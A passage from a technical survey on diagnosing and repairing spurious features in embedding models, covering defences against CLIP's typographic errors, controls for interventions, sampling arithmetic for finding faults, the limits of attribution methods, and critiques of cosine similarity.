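To find candidates, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention each head directed there. They then went through the heads in order, keeping a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point, or when switching off each of ten heads in a row had not helped. In the smallest model, they switched off 8 of 144 heads.

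They also moved the class token's attention away from the patches step by step in the selected heads. The more attention they moved, the less likely CLIP was to choose the written word and the more likely to choose the object. Moving attention towards the patches had the opposite effect. A gradual response in both directions is stronger evidence of a cause than a single change.

The method worked well, but blurring the text in the pictures before they reached the encoder worked better. The table shows accuracy on pictures with a misleading word. For the last column, a text detector found the words and the software blurred only those areas.

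| Size of CLIP model | Unchanged | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG (largest) | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. But it requires running a detector on every new picture, whereas switching off heads adds no work once they have been selected.

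As expected, switching off heads also made CLIP worse at recognising words. On a test of matching pictures of words to the right word, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. This loss matters little for classifying skin lesions, and the repair raised melanoma accuracy from 62.1% to 81.4% on the pictures with misleading labels and slightly on the original pictures. In a search engine that covers posters or packaging, the same loss would be a serious fault.

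Hufe and colleagues needed class labels to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a way to choose them from unlabelled pictures. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that keeps each head's features separate. For each feature $c$, they took the $N$ pictures that activated it and calculated the average cosine between their CLIP embeddings $e_i$:

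$$CS(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats activates on similar pictures, so its score is high. A feature for writing activates on book covers, watermarks and product labels, which have little else in common, so its score is low. The researchers averaged the scores for each head and suppressed the heads whose average was at least one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

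Across five CLIP models, this raised average accuracy on a small set of objects with misleading sticky notes from 45.6% to 82.4%, while the method from *Dyslexify* reached 63.7%. On another set of sticky notes, both methods reached 70.9%. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for a picture reduced this loss to about 0.2 points but also gave up some of the protection. That version needed some labels, because the researchers used labelled pictures to choose the threshold for "unusually strong".

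A trained set of features may not be necessary. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had earlier tried random directions in each head's output and kept those that responded most to areas with text. This also improved CLIP's accuracy on pictures with misleading words.

### Controls that change the conclusion

Comparing the selected heads with only one random set can mislead, as Liu and colleagues' label-free study shows. For each CLIP model, they suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the selected set. In the largest model, suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 12.8 points, while suppressing the random sets lowered it by 3.7 points on average. But the best random set raised it by 12.6 points, so someone who had tried only that set would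 have concluded that the choice of heads made no difference.

Another control tested whether the heads respond to text. The researchers added a border to each picture and either filled it with words, scrambled letters or a texture, or left it blank. They then ranked the heads by their response to the border and compared this ranking with how much suppressing each head helped.

Scrambled letters predicted the benefit slightly better than real words, so the heads seem to respond to letter shapes whether or not the words make sense. In a larger model, borders without letters predicted it much less well. But in the smallest model, a blank border worked almost as well as real words, with a rank correlation of about 0.55 compared with 0.57. Some of this model's "text heads" may therefore respond to borders in general. This would matter for scanned tables, where nearly every page has a border.

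The label-free score also had a weakness, because it used CLIP's embeddings to look for a fault in CLIP. When the researchers added one of just five words to each picture, CLIP placed pictures with the same word close together, so features for writing seemed to respond to similar objects. In the smallest model, the score's correlation with the actual benefit fell from 0.61 to 0.17. Measuring the pictures' similarity with DINOv2 instead avoided the problem, so it is safer to judge a suspected fault with a reference model that doesn't share it.

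A repair for one version of CLIP may not work as well in another encoder. Results were weaker in newer image encoders that process pictures for language models. Suppressing the selected heads modestly improved how well Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL answered questions about pictures with misleading text. In Gemma 3, suppressing random heads helped about as much, except on the hardest questions. In InternVL3.5, suppression had almost no effect.

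Nearly all these tests of CLIP compared a picture with the names of objects. Image search compares pictures with each other, so anyone who repairs CLIP for that purpose should also check whether the repair has moved unrelated pictures with the same word farther apart.

### Repairing the encoder, the input or a later step

Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the encoder because many applications may share it. If each team corrects only its own classifier, the next team will inherit the fault. But a repaired encoder produces different embeddings, so its users have to embed their collections again and retrain any classifiers. The repair may also remove something that another application needs, as the loss of word recognition shows. Some repairs leave the encoder's weights unchanged. For example, Ram and colleagues restored forgotten words by adding a vector to each finished embedding.

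For an embedding $h$, the simplest way to remove an influence afterwards is to subtract its direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and could be the average change in the embedding when someone inserts the logo. In the small linear example with a truck, a logo and a tree, inserting the logo changes only the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate turns the embeddings $(1,2)$ and $(0.5,3)$ into $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, so their dot product falls from 6.5 to 0.5, which is the contribution of the trucks. But it also removes the tree, which the second coordinate represented too. This method works with stored embeddings, even from a closed model, as long as one can embed a few hundred pairs of pictures with and without the logo.

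If the problem affects only one classifier, correcting that classifier is less disruptive. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways to correct a classifier when training pictures are few and an irrelevant feature almost always accompanies one class. The most consistent method generated edited pictures that break this link and added them to the training data. The other four required information about which training pictures contained the irrelevant feature. An automatic method for finding those pictures worked poorly when very few of them broke the usual pattern. Having so few exceptions also made it hard to choose good settings, just as ten false positives are too few to compare repairs for the X-ray classifier.

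*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows how an intervention can lead directly to such a repair. It examined a classifier that uses DINOv3's embeddings to distinguish freight from passenger railway cars, changing features and recording which changes reversed the classifier's decision. Rail tracks and graffiti both affected the decision. Correcting the classifier raised its average accuracy across groups of pictures with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, a small gain, but one that removed more than a fifth of the remaining errors.

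Changing the input is often the best option when software can find the irrelevant feature reliably. It doesn't change the encoder, so it works with a closed model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a version that removes recurring visual patterns instead of single pixels. This version removed less, which leaves more of the real content intact: for three artificial marks, a classifier's accuracy peaked after 1.0 to 5.8% of the patterns were removed, compared with 5.7 to 9.6% of the pixels when LRP was used to select them.

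### A procedure for one suspected feature

The test starts with new pairs and a prediction that could be false, such as "Adding this logo to two unrelated pictures will raise their cosine more than adding a blank patch of the same size." In a false match, removing the suspected feature from one item should lower the score. In a pair that the model places far apart, adding the feature to both items should raise the score. Both tests are useful because a feature can be enough to create a match without being necessary for it. Two garbage trucks might stay close after someone covers their logos because they are both garbage trucks.

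At least one control should change the input by a similar amount without changing the suspected feature. For a logo, the controls could be a blank patch and a patch with scrambled letters. For a repeated medical term, the control could be another word of similar length and frequency. It is also worth trying a few changes that the attributions did not suggest. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that attribution can miss faults such as sensitivity to an object's rotation.

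If the effect is real, the first repair to try is the least disruptive one, usually cleaning the input. Any setting, such as the number of feature maps to remove, should be chosen on different items from those used in the final test. A repair inside the model should also be compared with about 20 random changes of the same size, because a few random changes may help by luck.

The final test should repeat the original intervention and then cover other uses of the embedding. For CLIP, these could include finding pictures by the words in them, recognising brands and matching ordinary photographs. The tests need to be large enough to detect a loss that would matter. With 400 pictures and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed unless one compares the results picture by picture. Without labels, one can list the nearest neighbours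 of a few hundred random items before and after the repair and have someone inspect the changes.

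## What the diagnosis cannot show

Tracing a match to a logo, and confirming it by adding the logo to other pictures, shows that the encoder responds to the logo, but not whether that response is a fault. It also doesn't show whether the encoder has other faults in pairs that nobody examined.

### Whether a feature should count

PubMedCLIP matched chest X-rays by the writing on them. This is a fault in an embedding for diagnosing disease, but someone searching scanned letters would want it. An attribution would highlight the writing in both cases, because it shows only what produced the similarity score. It can't show whether the writing should have affected the score, which depends on what the embedding is for.

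The standard for what counts as a fault has to come from the embedding's intended use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call a feature spurious if it predicts the answer but has no meaningful connection to the process behind the data. A hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, for instance, has no bearing on the patient's age. They add that deciding which features are spurious ultimately takes subject expertise.

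The standard for relevance could instead come from the data. A feature could count as relevant if it predicts the diagnosis in every hospital, and as irrelevant if it does so in only one. This would catch many hospital tags, but it requires diagnoses from several hospitals, and it fails if they all share a habit, such as marking urgent cases on the scan.

The word "similar" is ambiguous for text. Opitz and colleagues point out that a similarity score can mix closeness in meaning with looser relatedness, paraphrase and relevance to a query. Two books might also be similar because both are written in 18th-century British English, which matters to a historian of style but not to someone looking for books on farming. "Two men are singing" is a good match for "Three men are singing" in a search for concert photographs, but a false match in a system that checks facts.

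Some faults can be recognised with almost no standard to judge them against. It is hard to think of a use in which adding "lucrarea" to an English sentence should make it more similar to an unrelated one. A list of expected features, written before reading the attributions, will settle most of the other cases and takes far less work to produce than similarity labels. But each application needs its own list. Kauffmann and colleagues note that detecting people in photographs may help with many tasks, even though it interfered with recognising fish.

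### How many pairs are enough

As with the astronomical tables, a random sample of $n$ pairs misses a fault that affects a share $p$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty pair:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Someone reading the attributions must check 299 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of pairs, and about 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. If they recognise the fault only half the time, the 1% fault takes 598 pairs. Measuring how common a fault is takes even more. If three pairs in a sample of 300 are faulty, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

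These numbers depend on which pairs the sample represents. A collection of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs. A search engine that shows each item's ten nearest neighbours displays at most 100,000 of them. If 1% of the displayed pairs are false matches, they make up only 0.002% of all pairs, and a random sample of all pairs would need about 150,000 to have a good chance of including one. A random sample of the displayed pairs would need only 299.

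The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. The 300 pairs that can be formed from 25 pages still sample only 25 pages. If 1% of pages have a decorative border that causes false matches, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 has one. Each pair in the sample should therefore consist of items that appear in no other pair.

Targeted selection finds faults much faster but makes them seem too common. Adding a random sample of the unflagged pairs gives a usable estimate. Suppose a reference model flags 2,000 of the 100,000 displayed pairs, and 60 of 100 flagged pairs turn out to be false matches. That suggests about 1,200 false matches among the flagged pairs. If 299 random pairs from the other 98,000 include none, the rate there is probably below 1%, or fewer than 980 pairs. The total is then roughly 1,200 to 2,200, or 1.2 to 2.2% of displayed pairs, far below the 60% rate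 among flagged pairs. The sample of unflagged pairs is essential because the reference model may make the same mistakes as the encoder and so fail to flag them.

Even a good estimate applies only to the collection as it is now. The inspection system that relied on fine noise worked well until the software began resizing photographs differently, and no sample taken from the earlier photographs would have included any resized the new way.

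### Features that leave no trace

The attributions for pictures of fish highlighted the people holding them, and Kauffmann and colleagues describe CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins as unresponsive to the fish. Anyone can see a highlighted face, but a viewer has to expect the fish to matter to notice that it isn't highlighted.

The embeddings still seem to have contained information about the fish, because classifiers built on them identified the right one of 16 kinds in more than 80% of pictures, which would hardly be possible from the people in the pictures alone. An attribution explains one score, and a feature that adds little to that score can still be present in the embedding. A blank area is therefore a reason to test whether the embedding lacks a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is missing.

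One way to look for missing features is to examine the whole embedding of a single picture instead of a similarity score. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, compute a heatmap for every coordinate of the embedding and then combine them. They recommend using absolute values to find features that the embedding doesn't capture. In a plain average, positive and negative values can cancel. If four coordinates give a patch the values −1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0, the same as for a patch that affects no coordinate. The average of the absolute values is 0.5, and it can be 0 only if every value is 0.

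This separates cancellation from a real lack of response. But the heatmaps are computed from derivatives, which can be 0 for an important feature whose effect has levelled off. A person still has to decide whether the blank patch contains a fish or a piece of sky.

Bertolini and colleagues also propose a score that requires no expectations. It is the average absolute difference between an encoder's heatmap for a real picture and its heatmap for random noise. When they randomised the weights of ResNet18, an image classifier, one layer at a time, the score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the damaged networks' accuracy. However, most of these networks classified fewer than 5% of pictures correctly, so the test mainly separated ruined networks from working ones. An encoder that has learned a lot about people but little about fish could still score well.

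The more reliable approach is to change the features that should matter one at a time. Opitz and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Weller and others had search models rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most of the models did no better than a random ranking, and some did worse. The researchers found this because they expected "not" to matter and built documents to test it, so this approach can't test a feature that nobody thinks of.

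### Scores near zero

False separations are harder to explain than false matches because a low score can mean either that the encoder detected little similarity or that positive and negative contributions cancelled. Two images of the same tissue might have a similarity of 0.1 because the encoder detects almost nothing they have in common, or because the cells contribute 0.5 and the difference in stain contributes −0.4. The first case needs a better encoder, while correcting the colours might fix the second. Expressing the contributions as percentages of the score doesn't help, because the cells in the second case would account for 500% of it.

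Listing the positive and negative totals separately distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show why the wrong image ranked higher. Comparing the pair with one that the model placed too close together does. Let $R_i(x')$ be the total contribution of feature $i$ in image $x$ when paired with image $x'$. Then for a third image $x''$,

$$s(x,x'') - s(x,x') = \sum_i \big(R_i(x'') - R_i(x')\big)$$

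Suppose $x'$ shows the same tissue as $x$ in another stain, and $x''$ shows different tissue in the same stain:

| Feature of $x$ | Contribution with $x'$ (same tissue) | Contribution with $x''$ (same stain) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Stain | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The cells raise the right image's score more than the wrong one's, but the stain has a larger effect in the other direction. This comparison also works for encoders in which even unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.7, because contributions that raise every score by the same amount cancel when the scores are subtracted. If the encoder doesn't detect the cells at all, however, their row will contain only zeros, and the table will show the effect of the stain but not why nothing offset it.

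False separations are also hard to find, because nearly all pairs in a collection are far apart and nearly all of them should be. Without class labels, the practical option is to create items that should match, by scanning a slide twice or paraphrasing a sentence. This finds separations caused by a new scanner or new wording, but not those between items that resemble each other in a way nobody has recorded.

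### Small signals that matter

As described earlier, a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. It is also a mistake to dismiss a feature because it takes up little of the embedding, since the model may still use it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss experiments that show how little of the embedding such a feature can take up. Their group published most of these experiments the year before.

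In the simplest experiment, a small network was trained to compute two properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was a linear function of the inputs, while the hard one depended on combinations of inputs. The network learned both perfectly, including on new lists. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Most individual neurons responded to the easy property, and even those that encoded the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

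A plot of these activations along their main directions would show clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were misleading in the same way. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property, while networks trained only on the hard property did not look especially similar to each other, even though they computed the same thing.

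Lampinen and colleagues give two main causes. Networks tend to learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the activations. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a complicated property in several ways that are not simple rearrangements of each other, which spreads its signal over more directions. The effect also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and it persisted with different training methods. Properties that were more common in the training data also took up more of the activations.

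For embeddings, this affects similarity scores as well as interpretation, because the scores depend on the same variance. Suppose that the easy and hard properties each have two opposite values, that the easy property makes up 50% of an embedding's squared length and the hard one 5%, and that the remaining 45% is unrelated between items. Two items that share only the easy property then have an average cosine of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, while two that share only the hard property average −0.45. The nearest neighbours will nearly all match on the easy property, and an attribution that shows this will be correct.

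The encoder may still represent the hard property, and a classifier built on the embedding could give it as much weight as the easy one. A fault that hardly affects search could therefore strongly affect the classifier, and examining similarity scores would miss it. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because training on squared error rewards them most for reproducing the strongest signals.

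Arguably, the imbalance isn't a bias, because the two properties require different computations. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy for this view, but argue that the analysis misleads researchers either way. Ignoring variance altogether would be no better, since many directions in a network are just noise.

Interventions help only partly. Researchers usually choose what to change by looking at the strongest signals, so they may confirm one cause and never test the others. A strong change to one feature can also hide the effect of a second, making the first look like the only cause. For example, adding a large logo to two pictures could hide the effect of a watermark already in them.

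At the extreme, a system's activations can be completely unreadable. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result looks meaningless but the answer is still correct. Lampinen and colleagues use this to show what is possible in principle. They also note that it is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use more readable formats.

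They mainly recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and looking for parts that the known features don't explain. For an embedding, one could remove the directions of the dominant feature and list the nearest neighbours again. If the new neighbours share something recognisable, that is a weaker feature that the first analysis would have missed. Describing behaviour completely is easier for a network with two outputs than for an encoder that handles any photograph.

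### Whether people notice the fault

Even if an attribution contains evidence of a fault, someone has to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022 with image classifiers. They trained some on pictures in which an irrelevant feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) always accompanied one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the feature to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every feature.

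They then had 200 people judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told about possible irrelevant features. They saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for concepts such as floppy ears (a method called TCAV), or the training pictures that had most influenced the answer. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

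| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had concept scores and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model. Without explanations, people who had been told about irrelevant features rated the faulty model above the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told what to look for. That is a little too strong, because heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt: they lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model, and medians on a five-point scale are coarse.

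The researchers also compared the heatmaps directly, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. When a picture contained the hospital tag, the faulty models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.88 to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. Sound models didn't rely on the tag, but their heatmaps often highlighted it too, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal tag-only heatmap. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on it.

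Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity values are hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the ideal, while perfect ones scored 1.000. They proposed training a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound model. Its accuracy on explanations from new models shows how much information those explanations contain, with 50% meaning none.

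For each irrelevant feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple drawings of shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. The classifier was right for 72 to 83% of heatmaps and 80 to 89% of sets of influential training pictures. It still did better than guessing when the picture contained no irrelevant feature and belonged to an unaffected class, and was right for 59 to 69% of heatmaps in that case. So the explanations contained evidence of the fault, but the researchers suggest that much of it is invisible to people.

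This answers the claim that explanations are uninformative, but it is little help to someone examining one encoder. The classifier learned from 140 models in which the researchers had planted faults. Nobody has 140 versions of CLIP with known faults, and a classifier trained on one kind of fault might not recognise another.

Earlier experiments, which Adebayo and colleagues review, also suggest that explanations give people limited help. In one, participants had trouble spotting errors in a linear model of house prices even though they could see its coefficients. In another, LRP heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its outputs for new pictures. In a third, heatmaps were no more helpful than the nearest training pictures. All these studies involved models that predict a class or a price. A feature-pair table contains much more to read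 than a heatmap, so people may well find it harder to use.

A checklist of features that have caused trouble before, such as logos, captions, borders, blur and scanner type, is a better guide to what to look for than the software that could suggest it. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that divides pictures into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. The checklist turns some unknown faults into known ones, which people and explanations handle better. For each item, some pairs should contain the feature in both inputs, because a pair without logos can't reveal a reliance on logos. The nearest neighbours should appear beside the attribution too, since they take little effort to produce and may be just as informative.

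### Whether the cosine means anything

All of this assumes that the similarity score itself is meaningful. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that for some models it is not. They studied linear recommender systems, which learn embeddings of users and items from a table $X$ of who chose what. Each row of the table $B$ is an item's embedding, and each row of $XA$ is a user's. The dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item. One common training objective is

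$$\min_{A,B}\; \|X - XAB^{\top}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^{\top}\|^2$$

The first term measures the prediction error, and the second discourages large weights. Both depend only on the product $AB^{\top}$. For any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal,

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top} = AB^{\top}$$

One can therefore stretch any coordinate of the item embeddings and shrink the same coordinate of the user embeddings without affecting the objective. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

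For example, suppose two items have the embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and a user has $(2,1)$. The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the items' first coordinate and dividing the user's by 3 gives $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(2/3,1)$. The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate this way instead gives a cosine of −0.8. With as many dimensions as items, one equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. An attribution could be perfectly faithful to any of these cosines even though the cosine's value is an accident of training.

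The result depends on the objective. If the penalty is $\lambda(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2)$ instead, stretching one set of embeddings raises the penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues stress that a unique cosine is not necessarily the best measure of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the pattern of cosines between items varied greatly with the scaling, even though none of the scalings they tried was extreme. They suggest training with cosine similarity from the start, or comparing users by their predicted preferences, which $D$ doesn't affect.

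Steck et al. (2024) expect deep networks to have problems like those of the linear models they analyze, or worse, but they prove nothing about deep networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that their warning about cosine similarity is too broad, because contrastive training usually scales embeddings to length 1 before computing the loss. Stretching a coordinate would change those lengths, so the scaling matrix $D$ can no longer be chosen freely. Scaling embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't help, since the arbitrary stretching has already happened.

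Bouhsine's proof wrongly treats a sum of positive and negative terms as zero only if every term is zero. The items $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are a counterexample. Multiplying their first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ leaves both with length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such rescaling preserves all the lengths only if the changes balance for every item, which is very unlikely with thousands of varied items, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

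The derivation is therefore a serious concern for recommender systems trained with dot products, but not for the final embeddings of most current text and image encoders. The case is less clear for embeddings from intermediate layers, because training usually doesn't constrain their cosines directly. The similarity between two pictures in CLIP is also a by-product of training, because CLIP learns by comparing pictures with captions rather than with other pictures.

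Normalising embeddings during training makes their cosine well defined, but it doesn't control which features the cosine depends on. CLIP's training normalises embeddings, and CLIP still matched garbage trucks by a logo. Bouhsine therefore claims too much in writing that the scores of encoders normalised during training "reflect genuine semantic relationships".

A well-defined cosine can also be systematically wrong. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines of BERT's word embeddings with human judgements and found that the cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after the researchers allowed for words with several meanings. The researchers needed these judgements to find the error.

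Human ratings can correct the scale of a score, but not every error. When Tacheny applied a cutoff of 0.8 to the raw cosines of six encoders, people had rated only 29 to 73% of the accepted pairs at 0.8 or higher. After calibration with an increasing curve, this rose to between 79 and 86%. But an increasing curve never changes the order of two pairs, so an encoder that scores a reversed instruction above a faithful rewrite will still do so after calibration.
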